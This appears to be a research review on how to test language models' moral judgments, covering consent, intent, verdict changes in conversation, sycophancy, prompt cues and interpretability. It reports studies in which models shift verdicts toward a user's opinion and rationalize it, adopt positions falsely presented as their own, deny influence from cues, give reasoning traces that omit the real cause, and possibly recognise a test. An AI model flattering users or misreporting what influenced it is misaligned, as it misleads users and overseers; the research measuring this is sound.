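*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) quotes the remark that consent "transforms the brawl into the boxing match". Consent removes the wrong of overriding a person's say over her own body, property or private life, but it doesn't remove wrongs to other people. If Dana's flatmate lets her read a diary that records what the flatmate's sister said in confidence, that permission doesn't settle whether Dana may read those pages. People also disagree about whether consent can make it permissible to injure someone seriously. A test of sensitivity to consent should therefore include both cases in which consent removes the main objection and cases in which it doesn't.

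Consent must also be valid. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) takes three conditions from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. A choice can be voluntary despite some kinds of pressure. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study of data protection law, a firm may usually offer a discount in return for consent, but consent given under threat is invalid. An employer's request to an employee is a harder case, because the employee may fear the consequences of refusing even without a threat.

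Consent that lacks one of these conditions is *sham consent*. A model that reacts only to the word "consent" will treat sham consent as valid, so the test needs versions of Dana's story that separate the word from valid consent.

| Version | What happens before Dana reads the diary | What the verdict should do, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with the word | The flatmate says "I consent to your reading my diary" | Move towards acceptable |
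| Valid, without the word | She hands Dana the diary and asks what she thinks of it | Move towards acceptable |
| Reward | She consents after Dana offers to cook dinner | Move towards acceptable |
| Threat | She consents after Dana threatens to have her evicted | Stay put or move towards wrong |
| Deception | She consents because Dana falsely says the police need the diary | Stay put or move towards wrong |
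| Incapacity | She consents while delirious with a fever | Stay put |
| Word only | A consent form for her dental surgery is lying on the diary | Stay put |

The reward and threat stories are particularly useful to compare because in both, Dana gets her flatmate to say the same words by changing what will happen to the flatmate. The story without the word tests whether a model makes the opposite mistake of missing valid consent because nobody names it.

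Let $w_0$ be the probability of "wrong" when the flatmate has said nothing, $w_v$ the probability after valid consent and $w_s$ the probability after sham consent. The two effects are

$$G = w_0 - w_v, \qquad S = w_0 - w_s$$

$G$ should be clearly positive. $S$ should be zero, or negative if Dana used a threat or a lie, because the threat or lie is a further wrong. Suppose $w_0$ is 0.8. A model with $w_v = 0.2$ and $w_s = 0.3$ responds too strongly to sham consent, though it would do very well on a test that used only valid consent. A model that stays at 0.8 in all cases handles sham consent correctly but responds too weakly to valid consent.

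Models may be reacting to a single word in a prompt. Liga and colleagues searched open models of up to 8 billion parameters for patterns of internal activity that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. The patterns they found responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the prompt was about.

### Thin evidence on consent

Evidence on how consent affects models' verdicts is limited. The closest experiment to a sham-consent test is in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which repeats a study of human judgment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer wants reward points for a trip and doesn't care what he buys, since he plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but lies about whether the purchase earns points. Eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet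 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played invented people and rated on a seven-point scale whether the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

| Average rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, after the lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent, after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Importance of the lie about the item | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance of the lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |

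People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more fully in that case. Legal doctrine implies that he consented less fully, because a lie that matters more should do more to undermine consent. Seven of the eight models also gave higher consent ratings in that case, which is the wrong direction by the legal standard, but their average shift was only about a third as large as people's.

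The low consent ratings are somewhat encouraging, because a model that reacted only to the customer's agreement would presumably have rated his consent highly in both versions. But the experiment had no honest sale for comparison, so the models might just be reluctant to say that anyone has consented. They also rated only consent, not whether the clerk acted wrongly, and a model could judge consent correctly but ignore it when judging the clerk.

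*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examined whether models rate a victim's moral character lower when the victim had given prior consent. None of the models, which included DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, did so. This is probably the right response, but it concerns the victim's character and not the offender's act. The models also refused to answer more often when there had been no consent, so the ratings with and without consent may not be fully comparable. Liga and colleagues included consent in their minimal pairs, but their main results pool it with harm, fairness, honesty, property and loyalty.

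None of these experiments compares verdicts on the same act with valid, absent and sham consent. Without that comparison on current models, there is little basis for saying whether they respond to valid consent or just to signs of agreement.

### Crossing intent with outcome

What happens usually matches what a person intended, so an experimenter who wants to separate the two needs stories in which the person fails to do what she intended or does something by accident. In one possible story, Dana and her flatmate own identical notebooks, and Dana opens one of them.

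| | It is the flatmate's diary | It is Dana's own notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Dana thinks it is the diary | Deliberate intrusion | Failed attempt |
| Dana thinks it is her own | Accident | Nothing happens |

In this table, Dana's belief stands for her intent. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated belief from intent by varying what an agent believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one of its eight scenarios, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn his hand, whether she wants to burn it, and whether he gets burned or happens to let go in time. Different groups of people rated how wrong or how permissible Jenny's behaviour was, or how much blame or punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each factor explained.

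| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These shares are proportional to the squares of the effects, so they exaggerate the differences between effects. The square root of the ratio of two shares gives the ratio of the effects themselves. For blame, $\sqrt{22/50} \approx 0.66$, so the outcome moved the ratings about two thirds as far as the belief did. For wrongness, $\sqrt{3/62} \approx 0.22$, so the outcome moved them about a fifth as far.

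The humanlike response therefore depends on whether the model is asked about wrongness or blame. If Dana tries to read the diary but opens her own notebook by mistake, a model that matched Cushman's participants would rate her action almost as wrong as if she had read the diary, but would assign her noticeably less blame. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, also conclude that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's state of mind.

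A model that responds to outcomes as people do isn't necessarily judging soundly. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* found that the outcome's effect on blame was about half as large when the same people judged both outcomes. Some of the effect may therefore be a mistake that people correct when they can compare the cases. A model that receives each version in a separate session can't make that comparison, so its blame ratings might depend more on luck than if it received both together.

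Another of Cushman's results is even harder to defend as a standard. In that experiment, Jenny's partner let go of the metal in time but then burned himself on a different piece. People blamed Jenny less for her failed attempt in this case than when nobody got burned, although her beliefs, wishes and actions were the same. A model that copied this response would be changing its verdict in the wrong direction, or at least for no good reason.

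Intent also matters more for some acts than for others. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) asked 241 people to rate how wrong deliberate and accidental acts were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Type of act | Deliberate | Accidental | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming someone, for example by poisoning | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Eating or drinking something taboo | 6.29 | 5.28 | 1.01 |

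An experimenter who tests a model only on harm will probably expect an innocent mistake to excuse almost everything. An equally large shift in its verdicts on incest would be too much by the standard of these participants. But anyone who thinks siblings who didn't know they were related did nothing wrong would say the participants' ratings shifted too little.

Some of the disagreement may be about what "wrong" means. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* distinguishes judging that someone has broken a norm from judging that the person is culpable. If the norm is that nobody reads another person's diary, Dana breaks it even when she thinks the diary is her own notebook. A model could sensibly answer "wrong, but not her fault", but on a yes/no question about wrongness, that judgment would count as a failure to respond to intent.

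### Whether intent affects permissibility

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill a hundred civilians nearby, while another drops a bomb to kill a hundred civilians and frighten the enemy into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine, such as Warren Quinn, think that the second pilot wrongs the victims in an additional way by treating their deaths as useful to his plan.

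T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intention doesn't generally matter to permissibility. Whether a pilot may bomb a factory depends on facts such as its military importance and the number of civilians nearby. If those facts justify the bombing, they justify it even when the pilot hates the civilians, though his hatred is terrible and should affect what we think of him. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly argues that a pilot who wonders whether he may drop the bomb should look at the target, not at his own motives.

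Defenders can reply that a person deciding what to do is choosing a plan, and that a plan to kill civilians differs from a plan to destroy a factory. If the civilians fled to a shelter, the pilot who planned to kill them would have a reason to bomb it, while the pilot who planned to destroy the factory would not. Scanlon can accept that this makes the pilot targeting civilians more dangerous, because he allows that intentions matter indirectly when they predict what somebody will do.

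This complicates the comparison between a Dana who reads the diary to help and a Dana who reads it to mock. The second Dana will probably repeat what she reads, which makes her act worse on either view. To isolate her intention, Dana has to do the same things in both stories. She reads one page, finds signs of danger, calls the flatmate's doctor and never mentions the diary to anyone else. A defender of double effect could still say that the malicious reading was impermissible, since Dana meant to humiliate her flatmate. On Scanlon's view, it may have been permissible despite her contemptible reason.

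Both sides think the malicious Dana deserves more blame, so a question about blame can test sensitivity to intent without first settling the dispute. If the question is whether the act was permissible, an unchanged verdict is a failure only if the doctrine of double effect or some similar view is true.

Experimenters writing such cases also need to know when an outcome counts as intended. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) suggests asking whether the agent would still have acted if the act could not have affected that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one would still divert it if the second track were empty, so the one person's death is a side effect. The malicious Dana would have left the diary alone if nothing in it could have embarrassed her flatmate, so she intended the embarrassment.

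### How models respond to intent

These tests build on earlier work. MoralExceptQA (2022) tested whether models could tell when breaking a rule is acceptable, *MoCa* (2023) labelled stories by factors such as whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated experiments from moral and legal psychology on models.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten scenarios. Both models rated an act as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means rather than a side effect and when it was avoidable. People show a similar pattern for means and side effects, which Cushman and Young (2011) attribute to a tendency to see harm as more intentional when it is a means.

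Yang and colleagues varied the same feature in newer models. In text, making the harm a means lowered Llama 3.2 90B's log-odds of acting by 0.42, enough to reduce a 50% chance of acting to 40%. The log-odds fell by 0.24 when written captions replaced the original text, and rose by 0.06 with pictures. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect was not significant in text, but with pictures the log-odds rose by 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. A defender of double effect would say that both models moved slightly in the wrong direction with pictures. Scanlon would accept a model whose verdicts didn't change, but his view gives no reason for a model to become more likely to act because the harm is a means.

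These experiments varied the role of the harm within a plan but, unlike Cushman's, didn't vary the agent's beliefs and the outcome independently. They therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes a failed attempt from an accident. A model might do well on trolley cases and still condemn Dana for picking up the wrong notebook by mistake.

Comparisons between models and people also depend on the question asked. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked about patients who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. Models and people gave similar ratings of a patient's responsibility for the behaviour. But models without a reasoning stage attributed notably less responsibility than people did for the disease and deprivation that followed, while reasoning models stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between models and people grew when the question used the word "fault" instead of "responsibility".

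Even a large gap between human and model ratings doesn't show which side is mistaken. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, people and seven models also rated how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution that would have prevented an accident. A person can deserve blame for negligence without intending any harm. When 90% of people took the precaution instead of 10%, human ratings rose by 5.0 points on a 21-point scale and the models' ratings rose by 9.7. When the precaution was cheap instead of expensive, human ratings rose by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, while the models' ratings rose by 4.4. If human ratings are the standard, the models' ratings rose too much both times. But the cost of a precaution is a good reason to judge its omission more or less harshly, so people may have given cost too little weight.

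## Changes of verdict during a conversation

The experiments on stakes, consent and intent mostly gave a model each version of a case separately. In an ordinary conversation, the user may add the missing fact after the model has given a verdict, and may hint at which answer they want.

### Why firmness is not a virtue in itself

A valid deductive argument stays valid whatever premises one adds to it. If a set of premises $\Gamma$ entails a conclusion $\varphi$, then for any further premise $\psi$

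$$\Gamma \vdash \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \vdash \varphi$$

Logicians call this property *monotonicity*, and defeasible reasoning, such as moral reasoning, lacks it. Learning that the flatmate was at risk of suicide can overturn the verdict that Dana acted wrongly, although everything the user said before is still true. If the user then adds that Dana knew the flatmate's doctor was already dealing with the danger, the original verdict is justified again.

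Both changes of verdict would be proper, so how often a model changes its first answer is a poor measure of its reasoning. A revision can be proper even without a new fact, if an argument reveals something the model overlooked. It is better to require that the final verdict depend on what the user has said by the end, not on how the conversation got there.

### 48,000 simulated conversations

Tennant and colleagues tested this requirement on 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday problems and half higher-risk choices that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one argument for an action and one against it. A scripted user presented them and finally asked, "So what do I do?"

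| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Order of the two arguments | For then against, or against then for |
| Number of turns | Both in one message, or in two messages with the model's reply in between |
| User's opinion | None, "I think I should", or "I think I should not" |
| Later remark | None, small talk, or a new constraint (the last two also in capital letters) |

There were 60 conversations per dilemma, or 48,000 across the four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The judge's nine-point scale ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with 0 for "it depends" and 0.5 for advice to do most of the proposed action.

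Small talk, such as a remark about the lovely weather, had almost no effect. It moved each model's average recommendation by less than 0.03, and all four 90% confidence intervals were within 0.05 of zero. The models passed this part of the test, though cheerful small talk is easy to ignore. Capital letters made no difference.

Relevant remarks had much larger effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and was instructed to introduce a time limit or physical constraint that counted against the tested model's advice. On the everyday dilemmas, these remarks moved average recommendations by up to 0.66, roughly from "it depends" to "do most of it". Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations moved least, by up to 0.40.

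A larger change of verdict isn't always better. In one conversation, a guest had learned that a resort exploited local people and damaged the environment. The guest then added that guards searched every departing visitor's devices, and asked whether to give up on exposing the resort. Claude advised the guest to leave safely, memorise the details and report them from home. As with the ship's engineer who had no internet connection, the constraint affected when and how to report more than whether to report.

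One weakness of the design is that the guest's message, like many of the generated remarks, ended with a leading question. The model therefore received a new fact and a push towards one answer at the same time, and part of the 0.66 may be a response to the push.

### The last argument counts for more

Swapping the order of the two arguments reversed the model's recommendation for or against the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Changing whether the arguments came in one message or two reversed it in 10–24%. These rates include some noise, because Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at temperature 0, and so could not subtract the rate at which verdicts change between identical runs. The dilemmas were also ones on which reasonable people disagree, and verdicts flip most easily on such dilemmas.

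But noise can't explain the direction of the changes. When the arguments came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards whichever came last. The table gives the effects in log-odds, where a shift of 0.5 raises a 50% chance of scoring above a given point on the scale to 62%.

| Model | Favourable argument last instead of first, two messages | Favourable argument last instead of first, one message | User favours the action instead of opposing it |
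|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

None of the effects in the one-message column was statistically significant. The models could evidently weigh the two arguments evenly when both came in one message, so the problem is how they combine a new argument with what came before. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the order of the arguments mattered about as much as the user's opinion. Claude barely responded to the opinion but still favoured the later argument.

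The effect of splitting the arguments across two messages seems to be largely the same fault. When the objection came last, every model gave a lower recommendation than it did when the same arguments appeared in the same order in a single message. When the favourable argument came last, splitting the arguments raised the recommendation clearly in two models and little in the others.

One possible defence of the models is that people often save their real concern for last. A user who mentions the objection, reads the reply and then gives a reason to go ahead may be showing which option they favour. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that order could be such a hint. An experimenter could remove the hint by having the user say at the start that a coin toss will decide which argument comes first. If the recency effect remained, the models would be giving weight to position alone.

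### Caution or bias in Claude Opus 4.6

On the higher-risk dilemmas, Claude responded to new reasons against an action but hardly at all to new reasons in favour. A new reason to act moved its average recommendation by only 0.15, so it still advised against the action. The same happened when the new remark introduced another affected person instead of a constraint.

Unequal responses can be rational when the possible mistakes are unequal. Suppose acting rightly would do an amount of good $b$, acting wrongly would do an amount of harm $c$, and refraining does neither. If $p$ is the probability that the action is right, acting is worthwhile only if

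$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If $c$ is nine times as large as $b$, the threshold is 0.9. A reason to act that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the advice at "don't". A reason against acting that is about as strong, and lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.8, changes the advice from "do" to "don't". An adviser with this threshold would look stubborn when given reasons to act and flexible when given reasons not to, even while weighing every reason fairly.

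Suspicion might also be justified. In the resort conversation, Claude pointed out that each of the user's messages had added constraints that favoured doing nothing. It was right, because the messages came from another model that the experimenters had told to change Claude's mind. Tennant and colleagues suggest that Claude may have recognised the conversation as a test. Such suspicion would serve a real user badly if the urgent facts were true, but an AI agent about to do something dangerous has good reason to distrust a sudden deadline.

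A flaw in the comparison also makes either explanation hard to establish. Each new remark gave a reason against Claude's own advice, so the reasons for acting were written for dilemmas in which Claude had advised against it, and the reasons against acting for dilemmas in which Claude had favoured it. Claude's advice may have been firmer in one set of dilemmas than in the other, and one set of reasons may have been better than the other. A time limit, for instance, is often a poor reason to take a risk.

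In a better test, acting would be the safer option. If the question is whether to shut down a faulty system, a cautious adviser should be easier to persuade for the shutdown than against it. A model that also resisted reasons for the shutdown would have a bias towards inaction. The experimenter could also vary how reversible the action is, because an adviser should be less cautious when a mistake is easy to undo.

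### What a 6.5% shift means

The headline figure of 6.5% for the user's opinion is the largest average shift as a share of the scale's length (0.13 on a scale 2 points long), not the share of verdicts that changed. The smallest average shift among GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models was 0.04, or 2%, while Claude showed no significant shift.

An average shift of 0.13 points is about half a step on the nine-point scale. It could mean that roughly half of the recommendations moved by one step, or that 13% moved by a full point, from "do most of it" to "do almost none of it". The second would be much more worrying. The shifts did vary widely between dilemmas, reaching 1.5 points in some.

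These figures don't strictly measure revisions. In the conversations with an opinion, the script replaced the model's first reply with "Well, what do you think you should do?", so the user gave an opinion before the model had given any verdict. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) argues for getting the model's own answer first, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the model gave in to the user, was uncertain, or was affected by the framing.

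### When a user's opinion is evidence

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Tennant and colleagues treat the user's opinion as irrelevant. They call a model's shift towards that opinion *moral deliberative sycophancy* when the model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict to suit the user. But a user's opinion can be relevant in at least two ways.

The user's opinion may be evidence about the case. In one of the dilemmas, the user suspects that a widowed uncle's new relationship has to do with an inheritance, and asks whether to confront him. The user has known the uncle for years, while the model has only a few sentences about him. If users in such cases favour confrontation 60% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, then a user's opinion in favour of it multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5, which raises a probability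 of 50% to 60%. Weak evidence of this kind would justify a small shift towards the user's view.

The user's opinion may also show which outcome they can accept. If someone choosing between a career in art and a conventional job leans strongly towards one, that is a reason to take it, because they will bear most of the consequences. A user's preference is a much weaker reason when someone else will bear them. For example, a user may be comfortable buying cheap supplies made by sweatshop workers for a charity event, but that comfort doesn't help the workers.

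If models gave weight to users' opinions because users may have private knowledge or bear the consequences, their verdicts should shift most where users do. The three models that shifted did so on both sets of dilemmas, including those written for AI agents, where a user's personal preference should count for little. This is some evidence of sycophancy, though a user may still know things that the text leaves out.

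The models' explanations also give some evidence about why their verdicts changed. A model responding honestly to the user's testimony would mention that the user knows the uncle better. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gave the charity organiser arguments that removed the guilt of buying sweatshop goods. A judge model flagged this kind of rationalizing language more often when the user had stated an opinion, but it also flagged some when the user had not.

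In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) attributed the same opinion to different sources. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale, then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured. The prompt attributed this position to the model's own previous answer, to the user or to another AI, and gave no argument for it. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its original one in 91% of trials when the position was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. The gap between the user and the other AI is hard to justify by the user's knowledge, because many of the dilemmas were standard ones, such as trolley problems, about which the user knew nothing extra.

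Models were most likely to adopt a position when the prompt falsely presented it as their own previous answer. The supposed answer came without reasons, so it was no additional reason for the verdict. Newer models were less susceptible, with GPT-5.4 adopting the position in 12% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%.

Wang and Koch also found that models often kept an adopted position after a counterargument, as Sonnet 4.5 did in 47% of cases, and they compare this to human commitment. But the prompt with the counterargument also repeated the false report, which may be the only reason the models kept the position.

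Resisting an argument isn't always a sign of good reasoning either. In another of their experiments, a persuasive argument for a position one or two points from the model's own moved the model 30–50% of the way there, while an argument for a position at least four points away moved it only 7–24% of the way. Wang and Koch point out that a distant view is not necessarily mistaken. A model that gives less weight to arguments for distant positions will accept small corrections but resist large ones, which it may need more.

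### Agreeing with both sides of a quarrel

One way to control for a model's underlying judgement of a case is to have the other party present it too. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum on personal quarrels in which the consensus was that the narrator had done nothing wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions in separate sessions, using only the forum's labels for "at fault" and "not at fault".

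On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this measure as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, arguing that favouring both users requires inconsistent moral judgments.

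That inference assumes that somebody was at fault and that both posts describe the same events. The experiment offered no label for blaming nobody, so a model that reached that verdict could express it only by clearing both narrators. Alexis Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewrite leaves out the worst thing the other party did, clearing that party may be correct. Restricting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, so the problem is smaller than it first seemed but still substantial. In the same audit, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cleared both sides 49% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

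It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, which should have removed most of the reason to side with the narrator. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's went from 67% to 68%. These models may be lenient towards the main character of any story, or may favour the label for "not at fault". Either would be a failure of invariance, but training a model to disagree with its users more often wouldn't fix it.

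*ELEPHANT* also measures emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing in single replies. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these measures count warmth as sycophancy. A reply can acknowledge that Dana was frightened for her flatmate and still hold that she should have asked first.

### Separating evidence from pressure

A user's message can contain both a fact and pressure for a particular verdict, so an experimenter has to vary the two independently. Guo and Cui (2026) use a crossed design to do this in *BeliefScope*. Suppose a model's first verdict on Dana is "wrong". The user's next message either adds that the flatmate had talked of suicide or makes a remark of similar length that adds nothing relevant. It also either presses for the verdict "acceptable" or neutrally asks for a final answer. The probabilities of "wrong" below are invented.

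| | Neutral request | Pressure for "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant added | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Suicide risk added | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The new fact lowers the probability by 0.40 in both columns, and pressure lowers it by 0.15 in both rows. An experimenter who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would see a fall of 0.55 but could not tell how much of it was legitimate.

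The neutral message should not change the model's behaviour. When Guo and Cui used a control message that encouraged the model to follow the evidence, the measured effect of pressure shrank because the control had also changed what the model did. The test also needs pressure towards both verdicts. If a model becomes more lenient whenever a user challenges it, pressure for "acceptable" alone would make it look obedient, while pressure for "wrong" would show that it isn't following the user. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) allows pressure in both directions on every story by writing the model's first verdict for it, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". Some of its pressure lines question the answer without naming the alternative, which separates the effect of doubt from that of a request for a particular verdict.

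Testing whether the model treats the user's opinion as testimony also requires varying what the user knows. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses a graded series of objections that includes plain disagreement and claims of expertise, the strongest from a board-certified specialist. Expertise is a good reason to reconsider a medical answer, but a weaker reason to reconsider a moral verdict when the case description already gives all the facts. In Dana's case, the user could be an old friend of both flatmates or a stranger who has already passed on everything they heard. If the same opinion moves the verdict more when it comes from the friend, the model is treating it at least partly as evidence. Pressure is the better explanation if the friend and the stranger move the verdict equally.

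Guo and Cui applied their design to small open models, using 36 scenarios from fields such as healthcare and finance, so the results may not carry over to moral dilemmas or larger models. They scored effects from −1 to 1, based on how much more often answers moved towards the favoured conclusion than away from it. When Qwen3 8B had to support or oppose a claim, evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure had an effect of 0.12. When it had to recommend an action, pressure had an effect of 0.18 and evidence had no detectable effect. A model might therefore revise its opinion of what Dana did mainly because of evidence, but change its advice about what she should do next because of pressure.

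Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it overcorrect. With such an instruction, Gemma 3 12B's probability estimates followed the user about 9 points less on a 100-point scale, but their total movement under pressure increased by about 7 points because some estimates now moved away from what the user wanted. A test that measured only agreement with the user would show an improvement, even though the user's wishes were still changing the answers.

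## Finding out what caused a change

Suppose a model condemns Dana, the user adds "It would make me happy if you took Dana's side", and the model then excuses her. If the difference exceeds the noise floor, the added sentence caused it. That sentence expresses a wish, names Dana, and makes the prompt longer. To find out which of these properties changed the verdict, an experimenter can edit the prompt further, ask the model, or take measurements inside it. Edits are the most reliable of the three, and researchers use them to check the other two.

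### Cues that point both ways

Blandfort and colleagues tested language models on each choice without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the matching cue towards option B. In their triage task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. The other choices came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday problems such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. The seven kinds of cue included a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result, hearsay and three worked examples.

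| | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in the choice rate | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Apparently neutral conditions that gave way more easily in one direction | 44% | 39% | 9% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

A condition counted as neutral if the model's choice rate without a cue was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The 39% for BBQ comes from only 28 such conditions, and it falls to 29% after correcting for the number of tests. The triage figure is more robust, at 43% after the same correction. A model can therefore look impartial on an ordinary benchmark even though cues shift its choices much more easily in one direction than the other.

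A *backfire* is an effect that goes against its cue. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had by far the most backfires, with about three quarters of its significant effects on triage and BBQ going against the cue. In one test, GPT-5.2 saved the younger group 57% of the time without a cue. This rose to 90% when the user preferred to save the young, but it also rose to 70% when the user preferred to save the *old*. This backfire persisted across ten rewordings of the cue.

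Using both cues helps to separate two properties of the user's remark. The two shifts average about 23 points towards the young, and this average must come from something the remarks have in common, perhaps that both raise the subject of age. Half the difference between the shifts, about 10 points, depends on which group the user named. An experimenter who tried only the first cue would probably have attributed the whole rise to deference.

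Control sentences can help show whether a model is responding to a cue's message or to its form. Blandfort and colleagues replaced the survey result with a survey about which group listens to more jazz, and the emotional appeal with a wish that one group preferred the colour purple. For DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, the emotional appeal moved the log-odds by 2.97 and the wish about purple moved them by 0.71, so most of the effect depended on the message. But for Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the real survey moved the log-odds by 1.63 and the jazz survey moved them by 2.94, so the effect of the real survey is poor evidence that the model was following public opinion.

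Reasoning reduced the effects of user preferences, emotional appeals and assigned roles by an average of 65% on triage and by between 5% and 26% on BBQ, but it more than tripled the effect of worked examples on both. In their reasoning traces, models often dismissed social pressure on principle but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. Three earlier choices to save the smaller group are not a moral reason to do so again, though it may be sensible to read examples this way.

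### Asking the model

Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and whether it had done so. In 78% of the 5,200 replies from conditions with a significant backfire, the model named the cue but said it had no effect. In the other 22%, the model said the cue had an effect. Only 100 of the replies came from DeepSeek, and 92 of those said the cue had an effect.

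The 78% doesn't measure how often denials were false, because a backfire is defined for a whole condition, not for a single choice. If a cue raises a choice rate from 57% to 70%, it may have changed only 13 choices in 100, and a denial would be true of the other 87. In one reply, GPT-5.2 denied that a remark about saving elderly people had affected it, and said it chose the other option because that saved three people instead of two. This denial was probably correct, because GPT-5.2 chose the larger group over 95% of the time without a cue, except when the groups differed in wealth. To identify false denials, an experimenter would have to rerun each prompt many times without the cue and check whether the model denies influence less often when the cue made a difference.

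In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the measured results of thousands of prompt edits to train models to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models then did much better on a new kind of question. Some of these questions used Reddit quarrels where the user had added an opinion about who was at fault, and the models had to predict whether removing that opinion would change their answer.

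This improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model's predictions of the other's behaviour were as accurate as the other's predictions of itself. A model's account of what influenced it may therefore be no more accurate than a well-informed outsider's guess.

Training can also make the reasoning trace more accurate. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a user's opinion changed a model's answer to a moral question from "yes" to "no", and the trace didn't mention the opinion. After training, the trace contained an argument for "yes", followed by a statement that the model was deferring to the user, and then the answer "no". The trace was now accurate, but the verdict still depended on the user's opinion rather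 than the model's own argument.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also alter a model's internal components and see whether its verdict changes. Liga and colleagues did this with 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They studied *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones.

Each model completed phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". Its verdict was the total probability of positive next words, such as "right", minus that of negative ones, such as "wrong". The experimenters copied the output of one attention head from the run on the better version ("Comforting a crying child") into the run on the worse one and measured how far the verdict moved. They did this for every head on 73 moral pairs and on 32 descriptive control pairs, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In each model,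 they picked the ten heads whose effects differed most between the moral and the descriptive pairs.

These heads may respond to something other than moral content, because the moral prompts differed from the controls in at least three ways. They had moral content, asked for a judgment of somebody's conduct, and contained the word "morally". Liga and colleagues therefore tested the same heads on 227 new pairs, with and without that word.

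| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
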